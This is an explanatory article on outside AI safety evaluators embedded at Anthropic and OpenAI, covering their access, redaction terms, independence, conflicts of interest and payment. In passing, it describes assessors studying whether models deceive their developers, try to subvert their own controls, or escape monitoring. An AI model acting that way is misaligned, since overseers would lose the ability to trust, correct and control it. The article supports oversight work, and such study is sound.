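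Software can reduce testers' exposure to harmful material by writing attacks and sorting replies. But people still have to check the replies that a grader marks as harmful, so the worst material may end up with a few specialists. A team can share this work and limit the hours each person spends on it. Independent testers usually have no employer to arrange this, and a contest may encourage them to work for as long as they can.

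### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The organisation, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misbehaving model can do damage inside a company long before it is released. Outsiders also need to know the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which they can't learn by questioning the model.

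In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require some redactions.

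OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. The terms differ between them.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether monitoring would reveal it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
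| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitors planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, without payment |

This work mostly concerns models that misbehave on their own, rather than people who misuse them. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitors is the closest to safeguard red-teaming. The new positions therefore create demand for people who can read training records and question a company's methods, but probably not for many more who can find jailbreaks.

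### Close access and independence

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to what he promised. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

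Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

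Even an assessor who can talk to employees may not be able to publish what they say. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

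METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this right is valuable but limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers know that METR relied on this evidence but can't check it. In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had much less to judge because they had seen only the company's own risk report.

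Critics also question whether METR is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic announced METR's terms, which prevent the company from suppressing a report. This answers part of the objection, but METR still can't make Anthropic act on a report.

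METR's October assessment is some evidence that an evaluator on friendly terms with a developer can still write an unfavorable report. NPR reports that METR's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation. But Anthropic could decide not to repeat the arrangement, and an evaluator that hopes to return may soften its language without being asked.

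Some conflicts of interest are hard to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills. The UK institute advertises that its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Such measures address conflicts over money and future jobs better than those arising from friendships.

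Payment is a separate problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, though it might want more of that client's business. Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, but a small nonprofit could not work unpaid for every developer.

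Demand for outside assessors is likely to grow. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its own pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. New assessors take time to train, so companies will probably turn first to organisations that already do this work, such as METR, or to consultancies that must find people able to do it.

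More access won't help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for outside assessments, which Transluce will use to describe the terms it worked under.
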